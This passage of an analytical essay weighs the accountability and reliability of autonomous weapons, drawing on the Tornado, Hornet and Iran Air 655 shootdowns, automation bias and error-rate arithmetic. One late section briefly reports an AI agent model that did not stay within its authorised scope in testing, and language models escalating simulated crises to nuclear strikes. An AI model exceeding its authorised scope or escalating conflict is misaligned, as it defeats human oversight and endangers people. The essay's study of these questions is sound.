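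Armed forces could also have a senior officer agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. Somebody would then have to explain the deaths, compensate the families or resign. But sending that officer to prison for something she could not have foreseen would be harder to justify, and Sparrow's condition requires that the blame be fair.

### Bo on machine accidents and soldiers' mistakes

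The international lawyer Marta Bo thinks Heller accepts the existing gap too easily. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she argues that errors in AI-assisted targeting come from people and machines together, so nobody can neatly compare human errors with machine errors.

Suppose the weapon at the river hits an ambulance. Somebody may have mislabelled ambulances in the training images, a tester may have left them out of the trials, and an intelligence officer may have reported that there were none nearby. The commander relied on all three. When a soldier mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a court can at least start with what that soldier saw and believed. In the weapon's case, each person contributed to the strike, and perhaps none knew enough to be guilty.

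Bo says courts would have to decide whether an attack caused by a fault in the system counts as the commander's act at all. She expects them to judge guilt less by whether somebody intended to hit civilians than by whether people knew the risks, or failed to supervise or stop the weapon. Courts would also have to decide whether a programmer's choice months earlier caused the deaths, which may be impossible if nobody can trace how the system reached its output.

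She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. A commander could similarly be blamed for software they could not inspect.

Bo's questions are serious, but they don't prove that more deaths would go unpunished. No court had tried a war crime involving an autonomous weapon when she wrote, so she was partly predicting. She acknowledges that ordinary air strikes already involve long chains of people who can each blame somebody else. She is also mainly concerned with mistakes, so a weapon that made none would leave courts with few of these problems. Governments could reduce the remaining problems by requiring weapons to keep records, giving named people specific duties and making it a crime to neglect those duties. So although no law could make a machine understand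 death, better laws could solve part of Sparrow's problem.

### A law that permits killing but doesn't require it

Law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might obey humanitarian law better than soldiers. In *Programmed to Obey*, an essay in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, they argue that strict obedience could still defeat the law's humanitarian purpose. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants but doesn't require them to attack every lawful target. In practice, soldiers sometimes hold back, but a machine that strikes everything it is allowed to strike would not.

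They recall George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War. He had a chance to shoot an enemy who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell didn't fire, partly because a man in that state looked like a fellow creature and not a "Fascist".

Shany and Shereshevsky stress that Orwell had a choice. He could have spared the man out of pity, on principle or on a whim. They think this freedom preserves the soldier's humanity and also matters to his target, who can hope to live as long as a person still has to decide. Once a machine takes over, they argue, neither side can reasonably believe that the outcome is still open. If the argument rested on compassion instead, supporters of autonomous weapons could reply that soldiers also feel hatred.

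Heller had answered a similar argument two years earlier with a story from the Second World War. British soldiers at Anzio saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill others, and that an army defending its country would lose if too many of its soldiers showed this kind of mercy.

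Another reply is that the commander can still hold back, either by not launching the weapon or by setting it to attack only tanks that are moving towards the river. Whether a machine attacks everything the law permits therefore depends on the instructions people give it. But she has to make these choices in advance, and nobody is likely to foresee the need for an exception for a man holding up his trousers.

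The argument is also stronger against some uses than others. If a machine replaces an infantryman or drone pilot who would have seen the target, the last chance of mercy disappears. If it replaces artillery firing at a trench twenty kilometres away, there was already little chance of that kind of mercy, although the gunners could have refused to fire.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their conclusion, particularly if the weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that developers might build a weapon that sometimes held back when the law allowed it to fire, which would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to do so. It's unclear whether this would satisfy their concern about choice, since the mercy would also be programmed.

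They suggest that human rights law or the Martens clause might require human control, but they don't claim that existing law clearly bans autonomous weapons. The Martens clause is a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where specific rules are missing. They acknowledge that lawyers disagree about how much the clause can do.

### The red line of August 2026

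On 25 August 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed a joint appeal they had first made in 2023. They warned that the world was dangerously close to crossing a "moral red line" of machines autonomously targeting humans. In 2023 they had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. This time they asked states to use the November conference to start negotiating one.

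At a press briefing that day, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people (UN Geneva, 2026). He also said that autonomous defensive weapons on ships had already caused casualties among combatants. These statements are consistent because the line covers only weapons that target people themselves, not the vehicles or aircraft they are in. Taken strictly, the dignity argument would also forbid autonomous attacks on crewed vehicles and aircraft, since nobody makes a new decision about whether the particular people inside should die.

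The phrase "moral red line" suggests that accuracy would not justify crossing it. But many of the appeal's reasons concern consequences. Guterres and Spoljaric warned that delay would cost lives and that responsibility for errors was becoming harder to establish. Larson (2026), in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, reported that Gisel defended the proposed bans by saying they covered the weapons with the greatest risk of violating humanitarian law. Guterres had been more categorical a month earlier, when he called it "morally repugnant" for machines to take lives without human control and judgement. It is unclear from the appeal whether both leaders would keep the ban if the weapons stopped making mistakes.

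### What better testing could change

A million trials without a wrongful strike would not satisfy Heyns's demand that a person make a fresh decision each time, because the trials would measure only whom the weapon killed. If that demand is absolute, no amount of evidence that the weapon is reliable could make it acceptable to use against people. The same is true if Sparrow is right that nobody can justly be held responsible for what the machine chose. But if a commander can be held responsible for what she could foresee, testing helps, because it helps her predict what the weapon will do.

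Test results could do more to answer Shany and Shereshevsky's objection. Good results couldn't restore the soldier's choice, but they could show that the weapon would save enough lives to outweigh the loss of that choice. Anyone who rejects all three objections has no reason to refuse a weapon that reliably does what its users intend and the law allows, so their decision depends on how often the weapon fails.

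## How weapons have departed from their users' intent, and whether supervision helped

In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American warplane. People were supervising the weapons each time, and none of those in charge meant to hit a civilian or friendly aircraft. Investigators later reconstructed what the machines had shown and what the people had believed.

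None of the weapons in the three cases was searching for targets alone, as the loitering weapon over the river does, so the cases can't show how often such a weapon would choose wrongly. They are better evidence of whether a person watching the weapon would notice a wrong choice.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and launches interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

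In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

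The radar had tracked a real object, but several things went wrong in identifying it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without working IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

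The specification was faulty too. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The software did what its specification required, so this, like the strike on the armoured ambulance, was a failure of alignment rather than reliability.

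The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets by itself. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

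The crew's training also made them more likely to fire. The army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little effort teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder and said that the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes. The inquiry's reading seems better, because a rule that permits a crew to destroy an ally's aircraft on this evidence doesn't reflect what the commanders wanted.

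### A missile that wasn't there

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements. But on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Scharre (2016) reconstructs the incident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank.

The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track, possibly because the army had arranged its radars in the field in an unusual way. The operator switched the system from standby to "ready" so that the crew could respond if they had to. But the battery was in an automatic-fire mode, in which "ready" authorised it to attack any active threat, so it launched at once. The operator either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten it.

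Nobody has fully explained why the missile then hit the Hornet. Scharre thinks the missile's own seeker may have tracked the Hornet because it happened to be nearby when the seeker switched on. The summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the case more simply: the Patriot classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile and fired at it. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better classification criteria might stop a system from mistaking an aircraft for a missile but would do less about a false track that already looks like a missile.

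The operator's mistake also differed from that of the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew knew they were firing but were wrong about the target, whereas this operator apparently didn't intend to fire yet. The standby order put a person between the alarm and the launch, as intended, but that person's only action was to give the launch command.

### An airliner reported as diving

The USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that combines powerful radar with computers and displays. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The flight was bound for Dubai on a route that led towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

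The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) sets out the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, alongside his superiors' comments. Data tapes from the ship that shot down the airliner showed it climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending an ordinary IFF code, but the crew believed they were tracking an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

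The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a radio signal from elsewhere. A crew member selected the airliner on his screen soon after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it was still reading replies from around the airport after the airliner had moved away. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far. He reported an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but it remained labelled as an F-14.

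The ship sent repeated warnings on distress frequencies and got no reply. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with his climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency. Captain Will Rogers had told his superiors he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he held fire when it reached that range.

Then one of the crew began reporting that the aircraft was losing height, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The inquiry could not establish why he said this. He may have read the falling range as altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit the situation he expects. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him. He later testified that he had relied on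 colleagues he had worked with and trusted.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the adviser's last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct altitude reports would have been conclusive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Both defended Rogers's decision, given what he knew. Fogarty did too, but added that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computer system for tactical information, he might not have fired.

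The false picture also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, claims that were corrected only with evidence from the tapes.

The radar data on the Vincennes were right and the crew were wrong, which is fair evidence for automation, but the case doesn't show that an automatic system would have spared the airliner. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so an automatic version would have needed a rule for deciding what was hostile. A rule based on a direct approach from a shared airfield and silence in response to warnings would have led the system to class Flight 655 as hostile even with its altitude read correctly.

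### Where each failure began

Divided by the kind of fault, the three shootdowns look quite different:

| | Tornado, 2003 | Hornet, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The aircraft's IFF didn't answer, and the battery lacked some codes | Interference probably created a false missile track | The radar was accurate, but a stray IFF signal reached the ship |
| Specification | The criteria for a missile were broad enough to include a landing aircraft | Automatic-fire mode allowed an attack on any active threat | The Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean |
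| Interface | The screen showed a missile symbol, and the crew had no wider picture | "Ready" also meant "fire" | The large shared screens didn't show altitude in real time |
| Human judgement | The crew trusted the classification | The operator misunderstood or forgot the mode | The crew misreported a climb as a dive, and the adviser didn't check |

A supervisor could have caught some of these faults but not others. The Vincennes adviser only had to look at his screen. The Patriot crew could have waited for the Tornado to turn, though at some risk to themselves. The operator in the Hornet case could have prevented the launch only by knowing how the system was set. None of the operators could have corrected the missile criteria in the minute available, because other people had written them long before.

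The inquiries also recommended different fixes. For the Tornado, the RAF's commander wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with air controllers after each take-off. After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe had suggested showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A better display would have helped the Vincennes crew more than the Patriot crew, whose screen clearly showed the computer's incorrect classification.

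### Why people believe the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without enough checking. Scharre quotes Army researchers who described "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among Patriot operators. A crew with this bias keeps the formal authority to decide but in practice follows the machine's output.

Accepting the computer's classification without checking it can be reasonable. A crew who have seen the computer classify hundreds of objects correctly learn that checking takes time and rarely changes the answer. In a heavy missile attack, checking could also get them killed. The Patriot also had a good record in its main task. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success.

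Patriots were operating among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. In those conditions, many of even an excellent system's alarms would be false. To use invented error rates, a system that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly one alarm in three would be wrong. An operator who trusted an alarm because the system classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly would be trusting it far too much.

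The Patriot's record supports the same caution. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Those two losses came in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is the rate that matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly. For a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, 18 per cent is a much better estimate of the chance that the alarm is wrong.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former testing chief, wanted much more restrictive rules of engagement if Patriots couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was its own. Stricter rules would have taken this into account, which the commanders knew but the computer's criteria left out. They would also have exposed the crews to more danger from any real anti-radiation missile.

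The Vincennes adviser made the opposite error. He trusted his colleagues over accurate data, so training him to distrust machines would have made things worse. He needed a habit of checking an important report against a second source before passing it on.

### Seeing only what the machine shows

Many supervisors have no second source to check the computer's classification against. Patriot operators saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. A missile icon doesn't show how uncertain the classification is. A crew member learns nothing more by looking at it longer, and a second crew member looking at the same icon doesn't provide an independent opinion.

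Scharre finds a similar problem in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, because a repair tag covered its indicator light. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open, because its indicator had failed. They were trained and attentive, but some of the instruments they relied on were wrong, and they couldn't tell which.

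He contrasts these failures with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an automated warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov had orders to report an attack, but he judged that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

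Petrov saw the same data another officer would have seen, but he doubted it because of his own idea of what a real attack would look like, which came from outside the system. The Patriot crew had less outside knowledge to check their display against. They might have asked whether Iraq was likely to be firing at them from that direction, but nobody had trained them to ask and they had about a minute. The Petrov story also needs some care as evidence for supervision, since people remember it partly because he guessed correctly. The same reasoning would have led an officer to dismiss a small but genuine attack.

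The captain of the frigate USS Sides was the nearest thing to an independent observer in the Vincennes case. He watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat to his ship, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly from experience. Fogarty's report also records that people in the Sides' control room talked excitedly about a commercial aircraft. Neither the captain's judgment nor this talk saved Flight 655, but they suggest that people with different equipment and a different view of the fighting can disagree usefully if they can share their assessments in time.

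A video link from the loitering weapon would help the commander at the river more than a message reading "armoured vehicle, 97 per cent", because an operator might notice a red cross or a stretcher. But the operator's only view would come from the same camera that fed the recognition software, so if mud covered the red cross, both would miss it. A second drone at another angle, or a radio call to troops nearby, would be a better check.

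### A minute to decide

Having a person in the loop does not ensure that the person has time to think. Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and much of his attention was on the gunboats. Crist put the real window for the decision at less than a minute, about the same as the Patriot crew had.

A commander also cannot simply allow more time. If the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew might have died because they waited. The unknown aircraft came five or six miles closer to the Vincennes every minute. Designers gave these systems automatic modes because some attacks arrive faster than people can deal with them.

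The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, supported by new software, displays and training. That would have been practical in Iraq, where there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. But the panel expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and air attacks, and the recommendation would be much harder to follow then because operators would have the least attention to spare.

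The loitering weapon over the river is easier to supervise than either, because it can circle while an operator takes a second look. The case for keeping a person able to intervene is therefore stronger for many attacking weapons than for defensive ones, provided the radio link works. The case is weaker where the enemy jams that link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy.

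### How much damage before someone stops it

Scharre argues that people limited the harm from the two Patriot shootdowns, even though they failed to prevent them. The operators halted the system once they realised something was wrong. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss were likely to recur. By Scharre's account, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 the next day, and the pilot destroyed the radar. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

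He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, intended targets, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long it takes someone to notice a fault and intervene. Armed forces must also add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at once, because those weapons are likely to share any software flaw.

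Scharre compares four ways of attacking enemy radars, two existing and two hypothetical, all of which could use the same sensor and targeting software.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Possible harm if the software picks wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | To fire at a known or likely radar | One wrong strike, fairly close to the intended target |
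| Harpy, a loitering weapon that searches for over two and a half hours | To search a wide area for radars | One wrong strike, anywhere in that area |
| Drone that asks before each attack | To approve each radar it finds | Usually one wrong strike before the operator can stop the next |
| Drone that attacks without asking | To send it into an area | Wrong strikes until it runs out of missiles |

Comparing the Harpy with the HARM is useful because it holds the quality of the recognition software constant. If both are equally likely to mistake a civilian radar for a military one, the Harpy has more chances to make the mistake because it can fly much further.

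Scharre's argument is weaker as a general case against autonomous weapons, because it compares how bad a failure could be, and he allows that autonomous weapons might fail less often than weapons a person controls. Suppose an operator who approves each strike makes one wrong strike in every 100 missions, while an autonomous drone fails once in 1,000 missions but then fires all six of its missiles at the wrong targets. Over 1,000 missions, the operator makes ten wrong strikes and the drone makes six, so the drone does less harm on average.

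The average, however, doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. If 100 of those drones fly together and share a flaw, all of them may fail on the same day and make 600 wrong strikes, even though the long-run average would still be six for every 1,000 missions. The operators' mistakes would be scattered over months, giving other people time to learn from them. A government that fears starting a war by accident, or losing a large part of its own army, may care more about the worst day than the average.

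Scharre doesn't think designers can remove this risk completely. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that failures, or "normal accidents", are inevitable given enough time in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to react. Each small fault may be preventable, but nobody can foresee all the combinations. The Tornado's loss fits the theory quite well, since it resulted from a broad specification, an IFF failure and a trusting crew in combination.

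Accidents can be inevitable without being frequent, though, and designers can limit the harm they do. After the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, regulators introduced automatic halts for sudden price drops. Scharre points out that no regulator can call a halt in a war, so armed forces would have to build their own halts. For example, a drone could stop after its first strike until a person had seen the result. The drone would be slower, and useless without a radio link, but it could not repeat a mistaken strike before a person had a chance to intervene.

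Human supervision in these cases therefore did less than many people hope to prevent a first wrongful strike, such as the one on Flight 655, and perhaps more to prevent a second. This suggests that armed forces should judge a supervisor's role partly by whether anyone can learn of a mistake quickly enough to stop the next weapon.

### Drones in Ukraine and language models in war games

The weapons in these inquiries are decades old, and the war in Ukraine has produced much newer ones. On many AI-guided drones there, the pilot marks a target and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. As with the Hellfire missile, this guidance mostly helps the weapon hit the target it was given, so even a large rise in a unit's hit rate would not be evidence about errors in selecting targets.

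A hit rate for these drones therefore depends on who counted and what they counted. A manufacturer may leave out drones that the enemy jammed before the software locked on, while a soldier may count every drone launched. Neither necessarily records what a drone hit instead when it missed its target. To judge a drone that selects its own targets, an investigator would need a record of every object it attacked or rejected, and of what each object really was.

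In August 2026 the Red Cross said there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous attacks on people, but such attacks could have happened without being confirmed. Wreckage alone seldom shows whether a pilot had marked the target, and the army that holds the drone's data has little reason to publish it.

Language models raise a different worry, because armed forces can use them to plan attacks or advise commanders. Researchers have had such models play national leaders in simulated crises, and some models escalated the conflict, sometimes to nuclear strikes. These simulations test what a model recommends in a written scenario, not how often a weapon would hit the wrong vehicle, and their results can change with the wording or the available moves.

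Language models can make supervision harder. A Patriot showed its crew an icon, but a language model can give a commander a recommendation with several paragraphs of plausible reasons. If the reasons are based on the same mistaken report as the recommendation, reading them carefully won't reveal the mistake and may make the commander more confident in the recommendation.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A general-purpose agent, which carries out long tasks by choosing its own steps and using software tools, could fail in the same way when planning military operations. For example, it could open a system that its users had told it to leave alone.

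This evidence, like Anthropic's doubts about frontier models, applies only partly to a small program that recognises tanks, because such a program only turns an image into a label and a score and has no tools for getting around its instructions. A good record for that program would not be evidence that a general-purpose agent is safe. Both are prone to errors in conditions that differ from their training, but the recogniser's errors will mostly be wrong labels rather than unauthorised plans.

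Evidence from image recognition is more relevant. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks that generally identified objects well labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Researchers had designed the patterns to expose this weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how often a network would make such errors in ordinary use. But an enemy would also have a motive to produce such patterns, and an operator who saw only the label and the percentage would have no reason to doubt them.

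## How much error is acceptable, and compared with what

Suppose the maker of the loitering weapon reports that its software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes only 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. The commander at the river can't work out from those figures alone how many of her strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. Whether that number is acceptable depends on what she compares it with, which could be perfection, the soldiers she would otherwise send, or the conduct the law expects of a careful commander.

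### From accuracy to wrong strikes

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the marked area, of which 20 are tanks and 980 are lorries, cars and tractors. The commander launches enough weapons to attack everything the software labels a tank. The software recognises 19 of the 20 tanks, but it also labels 1 per cent of the other vehicles, or about ten, as tanks. The weapons therefore make about 29 attacks, and about a third of these hit vehicles that are not tanks, even though the software labelled almost 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly.

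| Other vehicles present with the 20 tanks | Share of them mistaken for tanks | Tanks attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 980 | 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Software that raised a tenth as many false alarms would cut the share of wrong attacks from a third to a twentieth. Even with the original software, the share would fall to one in 200 if the commander used it where there was hardly any other traffic. This comparison is the best numerical argument for limits like the ICRC's on where people may use autonomous weapons. Sparrow rejects these weapons on other grounds, but he grants that doubts about whether they can discriminate don't rule out constrained roles against particular kinds of target. He thinks their use against infantry in towns is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable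 future.

Anyone who proposes an acceptable error rate must also say what it is a percentage of. A farmer who drives through the area has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked in both the first and last rows of the table, even though the amount of other traffic differs. A rule that allowed errors on 1 per cent of the vehicles present would permit both operations, but the operation on the busy road would far exceed a limit of errors in 1 per cent of attacks.

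The commander could also set the software to require a closer match. Suppose it then found only 16 of the 20 tanks but mislabelled one other vehicle instead of ten. She would let three more tanks through to spare nine other vehicles. Whether she should accept this depends on what the tanks would do at the crossing and who is in the other vehicles, and no measure of accuracy includes either.

The false-alarm rate can change with conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation that urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current AI models are most fragile, such as when communications fail. If smoke and decoys raised the rate on the busy road from 1 to 5 per cent, the weapons would attack 49 other vehicles along with the 19 tanks, so about seven in ten attacks would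 be wrong.

### A thousand weapons with the same flaw

Suppose an army launches 1,000 weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of striking the wrong target. On average there will be ten wrong strikes, whether or not the errors are related. If the weapons fail independently, the number will nearly always be between three and 20. If they share a flaw that makes them all fail together, there is a 99 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

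Scharre's 2015 Defense One article, *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, warns that autonomous weapons could perform perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time and still fail very badly in the remaining cases. Suppose an army makes 1,000 autonomous attacks a day with that success rate. If the errors are independent, it will make about one wrong strike every ten days. If all the weapons fail together, the same success rate means an average of 27 years without a wrong strike, followed by 1,000 in a day.

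Real weapons would fall between these extremes. A flaw in recognizing one model of ambulance would cause errors only where that model is in use. An army could reduce the risk of many weapons failing at once by launching them in small batches, or by using recognition programs that different teams had trained on different images. An error standard for a large force would therefore need to limit simultaneous failures as well as the average error rate.

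People who rely on the same false report can also go wrong together, although Scharre sees the variety of human judgement as a protection against such mass failure. Larry Lewis gives an example in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), a study of recent US operations. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, Marines who had lost track of a neighbouring company told American pilots that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge. The aircraft attacked the company at least eight times in about 20 minutes, and American fire killed at least ten Marines. The pilots repeated the same mistake in each attack, but only at that bridge and only until somebody realised what was happening.

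### No error at all

The strictest standard would forbid any weapon that might ever choose the wrong target. An army could rarely promise this, even if it used only conventional software without machine learning. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but this took teams of engineers a great deal of labour, and the program had only about 500,000 lines. Most programming errors would never cause a wrongful strike, but with so many, it would be hard to guarantee that none could.

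Engineers usually work to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must achieve. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) applies this idea to autonomous weapons. If a bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, somebody is responsible, perhaps the engineer who used too much sand in the concrete or the inspector who approved it. If a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys the bridge, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger one would have taken money needed elsewhere.

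For some products, a single failure can't show whether the tolerance level was met. Simpson and Müller's example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a doctor with one hallucinating patient can't tell whether the drug is within the limit without knowing how many other people took it. A strike on one ambulance likewise doesn't show that a weapon errs more often than its users had accepted.

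Simpson and Müller call a demand for no error a strict tolerance level, under which somebody is normally to blame for every wrongful death. They reject it for autonomous weapons, and say that in principle it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They use this ratio as an illustration and don't propose it as a limit. In their view, whether a ratio is acceptable depends on the risk civilians would face without the weapon.

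### The average soldier

Some supporters would accept a machine that does about as well as a person. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must use autonomous weapons once these follow the laws of war as well as systems with a human in the loop, such as drones, do on average. It adds that fewer soldiers would then suffer the psychological and moral burden of killing. Applying this standard requires knowing how often people choose the wrong target, and no good general figure exists.

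Lewis, whose data are the best known, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases troops deliberately attacked people they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting bystanders near a real target. In Kunar province in 2011, for example, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw figures moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four. CNA also reports that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 per cent) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

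These figures show that people often make selection errors, but they are shares of the harm, not error rates. Lewis's "about half" is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose troops made 10,000 attacks, and 20 harmed civilians, ten of them through misidentification. Misidentification would account for half of the harmful attacks and one in every 1,000 attacks overall. If 2,000 attacks had harmed civilians, 1,000 of them through misidentification, the share would still be half, but the error rate would be one in ten.

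His study also doesn't state how many incidents the figure covers. The figure can include only incidents that the investigators knew about, and it comes from a war in which the enemy wore no uniform and lived among civilians. CNA (2022) later used several thousand real incidents of civilian harm to describe how such harm happens, but an error rate would also require a count of the attacks that went right.

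Lewis does report one comparison of rates. In his 2013 study of air attacks in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. He attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and inadequate procedures, which forces adopted because they trusted the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. He warns that the result applies only to that time and setting, and the 2018 report gives the ratio without the number of strikes behind it.

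People controlled both kinds of aircraft, so if the finding is right, the human error rate varied tenfold with the organisation around the person firing. An autonomous weapon could then have met the standard proposed on the Blog of the APA by matching the average drone crew, and still have caused such incidents ten times as often as aircraft with pilots on board. Corn's standard has the same gap, and filling it would require specifying the unit, equipment and procedures as well as the kind of soldier.

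### Best practice, and what usually happens

A tougher standard would compare the machine with people working at their best. Lewis describes how the international force in Afghanistan changed its methods after an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. Planners began to place snipers in advance so that troops would rely less on artillery and bombs. They also studied normal daily life in an area so that the force would be less likely to mistake it for preparations for an attack. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or increase in its own casualties.

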